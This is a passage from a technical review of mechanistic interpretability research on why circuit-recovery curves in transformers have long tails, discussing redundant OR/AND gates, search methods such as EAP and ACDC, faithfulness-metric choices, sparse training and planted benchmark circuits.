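When the OR gate is intact, ablating either head alone leaves the output at 1. Both heads therefore have an effect of exactly zero and rank last, even though ablating them together changes the output to 0. Estimating single-edge effects more accurately can't help, because zero is the correct value.

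An OR gate like this can give a compact circuit a very long recovery curve. For example, suppose a model has 40 edges, one of which provides 90% of the performance. An OR gate with two incoming edges provides the other 10%. The remaining 37 edges do nothing useful, but chance variation in the prompts gives each a tiny score. The 90% edge ranks first, the 37 idle edges come next, and the two OR edges come last. As edges are added in this order, recovery stays at 90% until the 39th edge, then jumps to 100%. The 90% edge and either OR edge would have been enough for full recovery.

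The curve in this example is a flat line with a step at the end. A gradual slope would require several small gates whose edges are scattered through the ranking, or gates that matter on different prompts.

EAP-IG can detect a gate that exact patching misses. If the loss is 1 minus the gate's output, it equals max(0, 1 − x), the same function as in the saturation example, except that two edges now share x. EAP-IG corrupts both heads together along its path, so the average gradient is again −1/2. Each head changes by −1 and therefore scores 0.5. This may be one reason why, on hypernymy, circuits built from exact patching scores did worse than those from EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues suggested an explanation less favourable to EAP-IG, which is that it may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

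AND gates cause the opposite problem when researchers search by restoration, starting with the fully corrupted model and putting back one clean activation at a time. Restoring either head of an AND gate alone raises x from 0 to 1 but leaves the output at 0, so again neither head has a measured effect. When the search starts from the clean model, as is usual, corrupting either head takes the output from 1 to 0, so both rank near the top.

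But a recovery curve is also a kind of restoration, because it starts with everything corrupted. Even when a method scores both edges of an AND gate highly, adding the first doesn't improve performance until the second is added too. If they rank 3rd and 20th, every circuit of 3 to 19 edges includes one of the gate's edges but recovers none of the gate's share of the performance.

### Gates in GPT-2

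To look for gates in a real language model, Chen and colleagues ran three search methods in both directions on GPT-2 small. They labelled the edges that only corruption found as AND edges, those that only restoration found as OR edges, and those that both found as ADDER edges. They then ablated one or two edges into the same node and measured how much of that node's effect on the model's IOI predictions remained, using KL divergence:

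| Gate | Both edges intact | One edge intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

The pattern fits the definitions closely, but the labels partly guarantee the middle column because they already reflect how the edges responded to single interventions. The result of ablating a second OR edge is more informative. Ablating the first left the effect almost unchanged, and ablating the second removed it.

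The gates also fit what the heads do. OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads (heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token) feeding one head that helps suppress the repeated name. AND gates tended to join heads with different jobs.

On Chen and colleagues' account, adding restoration to the search should improve recovery for EAP but make little difference for ACDC and Edge Pruning. EAP tests each edge with all the others intact, so it should miss OR gates entirely. ACDC prunes edges one after another, and Edge Pruning trains a mask that determines which edges to keep. Both should keep at least one edge of each OR gate, which is enough for recovery.

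At matched sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges, EAP's circuits became clearly more faithful when the score combined both directions, while the faithfulness of ACDC's and Edge Pruning's circuits stayed about the same. This is good evidence that some of EAP's shortfall in GPT-2 small comes from redundant edges that it can't detect.

A removal test also supports this explanation. After Chen and colleagues removed EAP's standard 5,000-edge circuit, the model still solved 29% of the IOI prompts, so working routes remained outside the circuit. When they instead removed the 5,000 edges that the combined search chose, the model solved only 9%.

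However, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two types. Single-edge scores work well for edges whose effects add up. If most of a tail is small ADDER edges, those edges are making real contributions, and a better search would not find a much smaller circuit.

### Measuring interactions directly

An obvious remedy is to measure how edges interact. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* gives a formula for two edges that enter the same component at the same token position. Let h be the component's clean input, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes to h that come from corrupting each edge. The interaction is the effect of corrupting both edges minus the sum of their separate effects:

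I = L(h + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − L(h + Δ₁) − L(h + Δ₂) + L(h)

For small changes, this is approximately

I ≈ Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at h. It describes how the gradient itself changes as the input changes. The formula follows from expanding each of the four losses around h. The constant and first-order terms cancel, as do the second-order terms that involve only one edge, which leaves the term that contains both. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes.

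For example, the loss could be −ab, where the two edges carry a and b and both are 1 on the clean prompt. Lowering either to 0.9 raises the loss by 0.1. Lowering both to 0.9 raises the loss from −1 to −0.81, an increase of 0.19 rather than 0.2. The interaction is therefore −0.01, which matches the formula: (−0.1) × (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.01.

If Q is zero in the relevant directions, edges can be scored separately, at least for small changes. Otherwise, no list of independent scores fully describes what the edges do. But circuit discovery makes large changes, since it replaces whole activations. On the OR gate, the true interaction is 1, because corrupting both heads raises the loss by 1 and corrupting either alone doesn't change it. The loss is flat around the clean input, however, so Q is zero and the formula predicts no interaction. The formula requires small changes and a loss without sharp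 corners, and the gate violates these conditions. A second-order correction calculated at the clean prompt would therefore miss the OR gate for the same reason that EAP does.

Testing pairs of edges by exact patching would detect OR gates with two incoming edges, but it takes a lot of compute because GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. It would still miss an OR gate with three incoming edges, whose output survives the loss of any two. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of possible combinations doubles with every component added. Their two-directional search needs much less compute, at most twice as much as the original method.

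### How greedy pruning depends on order and threshold

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, deals with some interactions by changing the graph as it goes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate the way researchers had been finding circuits by hand:

1. Start at the output node with every edge intact.
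2. Corrupt one edge into the current node and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the pruned model's.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the earlier nodes to the input.

On an OR gate, ACDC removes the first edge it tests because corrupting that edge doesn't change the output. The second edge is then the only one left, so corrupting it changes the output and ACDC keeps it. Which edge ACDC keeps depends only on the order in which it tests them.

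The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the size of the circuit. Suppose a node works if it receives edge A, or if it receives all ten of the edges B1 to B10. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the B edges are enough. It must then keep all ten of them, so the circuit has ten edges. If it tests B1 first, it removes B1 because A is enough, then removes B2 to B10 for the same reason, which leaves a circuit of one edge. Both circuits recover all of the loss, and ACDC never revisits an earlier decision to check for a smaller one.

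Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which edges are tested as a setting to choose. They tested edges from later layers first and found one case in which the order affected the results. Chen and colleagues measured how much circuits varied by running each search method on IOI with 30 random seeds. At 5,000 edges, pairs of circuits from standard ACDC differed by an average of 127 more edges than pairs from the version that also used restoration. For Edge Pruning, the corresponding difference was about 510 edges.

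ACDC's threshold, τ, limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ at 0.01, ACDC could remove 200 edges that each raise the divergence by 0.009, for a total of 1.8. With τ at 0.008, it would keep all 200. A recovery curve drawn from these two runs would show a sudden jump, even though the model's performance depends on many small, equal contributions. ACDC also runs a separate search at each threshold, so a larger circuit on its curve needn't contain all the edges of a smaller one, whereas EAP's curve adds edges from a single ranked list.

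ACDC can find small circuits. On the task of completing a range of years, it selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already identified by hand. But other work suggests that pruning often leaves edges that a circuit doesn't need.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data and ran each extraction three times. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

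Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Several routes can carry the same information, so small differences in the prompts change which ones ACDC selects. They also checked that their method could detect real differences, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, with separate components for each rule. There, the method found different circuits with different functions.

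The result shows that counting a circuit's edges can overstate the size of the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about the tail, because the 99% is a share of the circuits' performance, not the full models'. Any performance missing from the circuits would also be missing from their shared core.

The choice of search method also changed circuit size in *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The study compares its own method, PATCHES, with iterative patching, which starts from the full model and repeatedly cuts components whose removal does little harm. Iterative patching generally returned larger circuits from the same model. The extra components did not make these circuits more reliable, since two of them failed on new data and none of the PATCHES circuits did.

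### How the test changes the score

Even a fixed circuit has no single recovery score. The best-known example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. They reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, which seems to leave 13% for components they had not found.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reran the test with different settings. The original version ablated whole nodes and replaced their activations with an average over prompts containing three unrelated names. It also kept each of the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Changing these choices one at a time moved the score in both directions:

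| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average activations | Higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Higher |

The first change is striking because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so an edge test matches their hypothesis best. Ablating nodes leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those that the circuit does not contain. Ablating edges cuts those extra connections and the score rises, so on balance they must have been lowering the logit difference. A score of 87% can therefore reflect both unwanted edges that lower it and missing edges that would raise it.

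The effect of using more prompts is a clearer case of measurement error. The original averages came from about seven prompts per sentence template, so they still depended on the particular names in those prompts. This noise caused some of the missing 13%, and no additional component could account for that part.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts first, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Dividing the totals gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%, which leaves a tail of 10%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%, so the circuit overshoots the full model.

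Scores also vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that averages close to 100% may score well below that on some prompts and well above it on others, so adding edges to bring the average closer to 100% wouldn't necessarily make the circuit match the model on more prompts.

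Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation destroys everything a component carries, including any information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must also contain the machinery to work that out. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar prompts keeps the information those prompts share, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The circuit under zero ablation should therefore be larger, with extra edges that compute information the average already supplies. A mismatch in ablations can also make a search method appear to fail. On two Tracr models, Miller and colleagues traced imperfect scores largely to comparing a search that used resampling with a reference circuit based on zero ablation.

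Some tests hide a tail instead of creating one. Many studies select a set of edges, then keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the set. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. In their Pythia models, it raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

In GPT-2 small, 50 selected edges might come from 20 different nodes. At roughly 200 outgoing edges per node, a source-level test would keep around 4,000 edges, or 12% of the model's edges, but its result would still appear on the recovery curve as a 50-edge circuit. Two researchers could start from the same ranking, and one would report a steep curve and the other a long tail.

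The comparison also suggests that some edge-level tails contain edges from nodes the search has already found. This is the case when a circuit fails with only its selected edges but works with all the outgoing edges of the same nodes. The mechanism would then involve few nodes but many edges.

The reverse test can also hide missing edges. Some researchers give the model the corrupted prompt and restore clean activations inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues note that the clean signal can then leave the circuit through edges outside it, so the circuit gets credit for routes it doesn't include.

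### From possible to actual

Saturation, redundant edges and a mismatched ablation can each create an artificial tail by making a small circuit look large. But a model that really spread its computation over thousands of edges would also produce a long tail, so these effects don't show that any given tail is artificial. Finding an OR gate in GPT-2, for example, doesn't show how much of the last 5% depends on such gates.

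The difference between the two GPT-2 models that Elimadi compared is hard to explain this way. A flaw that affected every model equally could not make the standard model's tail eight times longer than the adversarially trained model's. Search error could still be responsible if the standard model has less reliable gradients or more backup routes, but then training has created the conditions for the error.

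Elimadi tried one correction for backups, a technique described in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). But he applied it only to circuits of 10 to 14 nodes, where both models were far below full recovery. The test therefore can't show whether missed backups explain the difference at 95% recovery.

To prove that a particular tail is artificial, researchers would have to find a small circuit that recovers the last few per cent on the same prompts, with the same loss and ablation. In an ordinary language model, failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

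## The case that training creates the tail

The claim that a model really spreads its computation across many components needs more evidence than a failed search for a small circuit. The usual argument is that ordinary training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. It doesn't penalize the use of more components, so a small contribution can persist beside the main mechanism as long as it helps a little.

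### Why training might spread the work

A worked example shows how this could produce a tail. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its score m for the right one is a sum over 21 components. Component i multiplies a signal of fixed strength s_i by a trainable weight w_i:

m = Σ over i of w_i · s_i

One component has a strong signal (s = 1) and the other 20 have weak ones (s = 0.1). The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), the standard loss for a choice between two answers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

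−∂L/∂w_i = s_i / (1 + e^m)

The denominator is the same for every component, so if all the weights start at zero, they stay proportional to the signals, and each contribution w_i · s_i is proportional to s_i². If the strong component contributes 1, each of the 20 weak ones contributes 0.01, for a total of 1.2. The strong component alone recovers 83% of the score. Reaching 95% takes 15 components, and 100% takes all 21. This tail involves no search error, because every component in it helps.

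The loss in this example also never reaches zero. At m = 5 it is 0.0067, and a helper that raises m by another 0.05 lowers it to 0.0064. The gain is tiny, but the loss has no term that penalizes a larger m.

Many training runs add weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours sharing a score across components. Suppose two components both have s = 1 and together must produce a score of 2. If one produces the whole score, its weight is 2 and the penalty is 4. If they split it equally, both weights are 1 and the penalty is 2. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would instead favour using one component.

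Dropout, another common technique, encourages backups to form because it switches off randomly chosen activations at each training step. If two routes carry the same information and each fails independently on 10% of steps, both fail together on only 1%. The second route therefore lowers the training loss even if it adds nothing when the first is working.

Language models also use the same components for many tasks. A head that helps with one task may slightly shift the score on another, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove the shift if it does no harm. The head then has a real effect on the second task without being part of any mechanism for it.

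But gradient descent doesn't always spread a computation across many components. Information that passes through an attention head goes through two trained matrices in a row, so a better model of its contribution might be u_i · v_i · s_i, where u_i and v_i are both trained weights. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. If all the weights start at 0.01, then by the time the strong component's weights have grown 100-fold, to 1, the weak components' weights have grown only 100^0.1-fold, or about 1.6-fold. The strong component then contributes 1 and the 20 weak ones together contribute about 0.0005, so there is almost no tail.

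Real networks could resemble either example, depending on their architecture, their starting weights and how long they train. Training could plausibly produce a tail, but finding out whether it does requires measuring trained models.

### Small effects across GPT-2

Gupta and colleagues measured how much individual nodes matter to GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts. They resampled one node at a time and counted how often the model then gave a wrong answer. An effect of 0.028 means that it was wrong on 2.8% of prompts. They compared the nodes in Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with the rest:

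| Nodes | Mean effect | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Outside the circuit | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

On average, nodes inside the circuit have three times the effect of nodes outside it, but some outside nodes have larger effects than some inside. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuit may be spread out or contain redundancy. The low effects inside the circuit are consistent with redundancy, because testing one node at a time underestimates the importance of redundant heads. GPT-2 also has many more nodes outside the circuit than inside it, so the small effects of outside nodes could add up.

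However, the effects of nodes outside the circuit may be smaller than they look. The measure counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway. If GPT-2 fails on 0.7% of these prompts without any intervention, a node that does nothing will have a measured effect of about 0.007. The middle half of the outside nodes have effects between 0.007 and 0.008, a narrow cluster such as a shared error rate would produce. The standard deviation across the outside nodes is 0.007, much larger than the width of that cluster, so a few of them must have much larger effects than the rest. On this reading, GPT-2 has a handful of important nodes outside the circuit and many that do nothing, rather than many that each contribute a little. The measure could also miss nodes that do contribute, because intervening on a node can lower the score for the right name without changing the answer.

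The comparison also leaves out the MLP in the first layer, because Wang and colleagues did not study it. Replacing its activations made the answer wrong on 99.9% of prompts. In GPT-2, "outside the circuit" only means outside the part that researchers have identified, which omits at least one node the task requires.

### Models trained on a single algorithm

Small transformers trained on one well-defined task avoid some of these problems, since no other tasks share their components. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three 10-layer transformers to convert numbers into another base and report one digit. For example, given the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the model should answer 15. On average, the models answered 99.83% of new questions correctly.

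Darade and Thorat then searched backwards from the output, keeping each attention route whose removal damaged accuracy, and masked all the others. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate routes, counted separately in each layer, and scored 93.40%. The other 80% therefore account for the last 6.4 percentage points of accuracy, and masking them raises the error rate from 0.17% to 6.6%.

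When Darade and Thorat ignored layers and compared only which token positions the three circuits connected, all three shared 17 of the 18 connections that appeared in any of them, so the search was not choosing at random. But Darade and Thorat describe it as a search for a sufficient circuit, which may not be the smallest. The result is also a single point on a recovery curve, so it doesn't show whether the missing accuracy would return gradually as hundreds of routes were added, or all at once with a few that the search had wrongly dropped.

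A second experiment gives clearer evidence of redundancy. To answer, the model must find out which digit the question asks for, and its output positions get this information by attending to the token that specifies it. Darade and Thorat blocked this attention in different sets of layers:

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |

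Blocking the first two layers causes a drop of 27 points, and blocking the other eight causes a drop of 9. Blocking all ten causes a drop of 68, almost twice the sum. The early and late layers can therefore partly substitute for each other, much like the inputs to an OR gate. A search that removes one route at a time would underestimate how much the later layers can contribute.

Since blocking attention can itself disturb the model, Darade and Thorat also left the attention in place and swapped in information from a question about a different digit. The model gave the other question's answer 68% of the time when they swapped it in layer 1 alone, and 99.84% of the time when they swapped it in all ten layers. Layer 1 has most of the control, and the rest is spread over the other layers.

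Counting every component that contains relevant information would be a mistake, because the output may not use that information. In the same models, a simple linear readout of the activations at the digit-position token could recover the quotient that a person would calculate on the way to the answer. But when Darade and Thorat swapped in information from questions with a different number or base, the answers never changed, so the output did not use the quotient. A network can therefore hold task-related information in many places while computing its answer in only a few, and only spreading out the computation would lengthen a recovery curve.

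### Trained models that turn out to be compact

Some ordinarily trained transformers have very small mechanisms. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned trained transformers into programs, the reverse of what Tracr does. They first rewrote each model in a variant of RASP that treats every path through the network separately. This step produces a program of 56 lines for a model with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four such layers.

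They then trained a set of gates to switch off parts of the program. The training objective combined the KL divergence from the original model with a penalty for each part left on. By varying the penalty, they traced a curve of program length against match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same predictions as the model at every position that counts. They considered a model successfully decompiled if some program on this curve reached 90% match accuracy.

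The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string both shrank to the same three lines. One line averages the tokens seen so far, the next turns the averages into scores, and the last picks the highest. Training did not reward compactness in these models, so ordinary training doesn't always spread a task across the network.

Whether training creates the tail seems to depend on what the model has learned. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They could decompile the models that handled the longer inputs, which they found for eight algorithmic tasks, but failed on the three tasks where no model handled them. They also trained models to recognise valid strings in 17 simple formal languages. Models for 14 of the languages handled longer inputs, and the team could decompile nine of those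 14 but none of the other three.

Most of the models that failed stayed dense. Huang and colleagues also tried pruning whole components of these models while keeping the original layer normalisation, which the main method replaces with a simpler linear step. Even then, few of the models became sparse before their match accuracy fell below 90%.

One explanation is that a pruned model has trouble reproducing erratic behaviour on long inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and pruned them again using only short inputs. Some could then be decompiled. Those that still couldn't are the best evidence here that training creates the tail, because they appear to solve a simple task almost perfectly without a compact mechanism.

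Different training runs can also produce different mechanisms for the same task. On copying a list without repeated items, a model with two layers and one head per layer could be decompiled, while one with four layers and four heads could not, although both were perfect at the training lengths. The smaller model became decompilable only late in training. At step 1,400 it already copied 99.9% of short lists correctly, but simplifying its layer normalisation still reduced its match accuracy too much for it to pass. Further training seems to have made this model's mechanism simpler.

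The curves are less informative about the last few per cent of recovery. Match accuracy depends on the model's top prediction, not on its score. In the earlier example with 21 components, the strong component alone always picks the right answer, so its match accuracy would be 100% although it recovers only 83% of the score. A three-line program could likewise match the model's outputs and still miss a similar tail. For long outputs, however, match accuracy is very strict. If a program agreed with the model on 99.8% of positions and its errors were independent, it would match only about 90% of outputs with 50 positions. This strictness may partly explain a dense curve on a copying task.

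### Changing the training and matching the loss

A direct test of whether training creates the tail would be to change how a model learns, keep its performance the same, and measure whether its circuits shrink. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

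They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. The circuits' nodes are much smaller than attention heads and MLPs. Each node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

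The pruning method uses gradient descent to learn an on/off mask over the nodes, balancing task loss against circuit size. It mean-ablates the deleted nodes, fixing each one's activation at its average over the training data. Gao and colleagues then repeated the search with different loss targets, in a sparse model and in a dense one with a similar loss on the training data. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

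Some of these circuits are small enough to read in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP detect a quotation mark and its type, and one attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' nodes from the otherwise intact models severely damaged performance, so the models depended on them.

Two more results fit the idea that ordinary training rewards spreading. When Gao and colleagues allowed fewer nonzero weights in a model of the same total size, its circuits shrank but its general performance got worse. Longer training improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The copying model's mechanism, however, became simpler as it trained, so longer training doesn't affect every model the same way.

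The 16-fold difference is weaker evidence about the tail itself. If the ratio is about the same at every loss, the dense model's curve has the same shape as the sparse model's on a larger scale. For example, if the sparse model needed 500 edges for a moderate loss and 2,000 for a low one, the dense model would need about 8,000 and 32,000. Moving from the moderate loss to the low one would quadruple the number of edges in both models. Sparse training would then have made the whole mechanism smaller without making its tail relatively shorter. In contrast, the advantage of Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 over the standard model was greatest at high recovery.

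Counting edges also favours the sparse model. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so 100 neurons that read from 100 channels have about 10,000 edges. The same nodes in a sparse model might have a few hundred. The dense model's circuit could therefore have far more edges even if it used only slightly more nodes. Unlike the dense models, the sparse ones also had a limit on how many activations could be nonzero, and they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

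Even the sparse models are not fully explained. Gao and colleagues describe a six-channel circuit that one of them uses to count nested brackets, but their account omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that contribute to the behaviour. They also report that pruning often leaves in nodes with a negligible effect, which they then remove by hand. In their more complex circuits, they find that concepts are often still spread across several nodes.

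### When a pruned circuit is too small

A later replication of this work raised the opposite worry, that pruning can return a circuit smaller than the mechanism the model uses. Its sparse models did have smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three language tasks, with mixed results on the third. Four further findings suggest that the circuits may not be faithful:

- **Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task.** In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes.
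- **A circuit can omit an important attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.
- **Nodes can change their roles.** One node responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned one.
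- **A circuit can generalise differently from the model.** The training prompts for one task always contained a man and a woman, and the pronoun referred to the first person named. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts.

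The first finding is the most damaging for any argument from circuit size, because a search with enough nodes to choose from can produce a behaviour by deleting nodes, including some that had been cancelling one another out. But the real task needed fewer nodes than the nonsense one, so circuit size still carries some information about the model.

The replication also found that pruning can hide a tail through the rescaling that layer normalisation applies just before the output. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and everything else in the stream has size 3. The total size is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, so after rescaling the right answer has a strength of 1 / 3.2, or 0.32. Now suppose pruning keeps two of the ten nodes and shrinks everything else to 0.3. The strength becomes 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.55, even though the circuit has lost four-fifths of the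 contributions to the right answer. If the rescaling were fixed at its value in the full model, the strength would be only 0.06. When the replication fixed it this way, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

These criticisms apply to the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training itself produces simpler mechanisms. They also apply less directly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because the replication mostly used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work. On the pronoun task, circuits had around 100 nodes under mean ablation and about 10 under zero ablation. This difference weakens the evidence that sparse training removes spread-out computation, but it also means that a recovery curve can be short even when many small contributions are real.

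The same uncertainty affects every model in this section, because a search or the researchers' own analysis sets the boundary of each circuit, and an ablation then measures what lies outside it. The 6.4 points missing from Darade and Thorat's circuits could come from many small helpers, from a few routes that the search dropped, or from damage that the masking did to the routes it kept. A more accurate search would make the second explanation less likely, but it would not distinguish the first from the third. To rule out search error entirely, researchers need a model whose circuit they know in advance.

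## Does the planted circuit alone restore the behaviour?

Testing a planted circuit by ablating everything outside it involves no search, so a badly ranked edge can't explain a failure to fully restore the behaviour. Either the model uses components outside the circuit, the ablation disturbs the circuit, or the labels don't match what the model learned.

Compiled circuits pass this test by construction. The circuits in InterpBench's main models often fail it, and the published measurements don't settle why.

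### Compiled circuits and discovered circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit:

- Preservation: on a random input, the circuit alone should be about as likely to score above the full model as below it. They allow anything from 40% to 60%.
- Localisation: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
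- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

The minimality test compares each circuit edge with irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. They call a circuit edge unnecessary if they can reject the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of the random removals.

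They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, one that reverses a sequence and one that runs `frac_prevs`, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. The other two, both in GPT-2 small, are the IOI circuit and a circuit that completes a range of years.

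| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Always tied |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results list that circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

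The compiled circuits' perfect record is less informative than it looks. Shi and colleagues could not run the preservation test on them because the circuit and the full model tie on every input, so they counted this as a pass by design. The localisation test is also easy for a compiled model to pass. The model is right on every input, so its score is nearly constant, and a constant is statistically independent of any other variable.

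The minimality result is more substantial, because removing any edge from either compiled circuit made a clear difference. But it depends on zero ablation. If Shi and colleagues had instead resampled from inputs of the same length, the edge that carries positions in `frac_prevs` would have looked unnecessary.

Failing the preservation test doesn't show how much of the score a circuit lost, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model but not by how much. A circuit that recovered 99% of the score on every prompt would never beat the model, so it would fail as badly as one that recovered nothing. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure the length of a tail.

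Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the discovered circuits, starting with the least important. They could cut about half of the range-of-years circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A discovered circuit can therefore contain edges that contribute little and still fall short of the full model. After they removed the whole circuit, the rest of the model still carried some information about how well the full model would do. This could mean that the model has useful components outside the circuit or that the researchers missed part of the mechanism, and only a planted circuit can distinguish between these explanations.

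### Removing one node at a time

Gupta and colleagues measured single-node effects in their 16 main InterpBench models, as they did in GPT-2 small. In the 14 classification tasks, an output counts as wrong if the model's answer changes. In the two regression tasks, it counts as wrong if the number the model outputs moves by 0.05 or more.

Under resampling, nodes outside the planted circuit had almost no effect. The largest effect was 0.09, in InterpBench's case 3, which computes `frac_prevs`. The next largest was 0.04, and no other model had one above 0.01. In 11 of the 16 models, every node inside the circuit had an effect of 1.00. Mean ablation gave the same small effects outside the circuit. Several outside nodes had much larger effects in models trained with plain IIT, so the strictness loss did reduce the effects of individual outside nodes.

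Counting wrong answers can miss a small loss of score, so Gupta and colleagues also measured how far each swap moved the model's predictions, on five randomly chosen classification tasks:

d = (D_swap − D_clean) / (D_source − D_clean)

D is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the right answer. D_clean is its value on the untouched base input, D_swap its value after the swap, and D_source its value when the model runs entirely on the source input. Swapping a node with d = 0 does no harm, while swapping one with d = 1 does as much damage as swapping the whole input. Nodes outside the circuit had low values of d, clearly separated from the values for nodes inside it.

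Under zero ablation, however, half of the 16 models had at least one node outside the circuit whose ablation made at least 1% of outputs wrong. The effect was largest in case 4, which computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing the median outside node made 75% of outputs wrong, and zeroing the worst made all of them wrong. Replacing the same nodes with their averages made almost none wrong. These nodes must therefore supply something nearly constant that the rest of the model relies on, which SIIT permits.

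### Removing everything outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues also ablated all the outside nodes at once, using mean and zero ablation:

| Case and task | Largest effect of one outside node, mean | Largest effect of one outside node, zero | Accuracy with all outside nodes averaged | Accuracy with all outside nodes zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: fraction of "x" so far (regression) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
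| 4: opening minus closing brackets (regression) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
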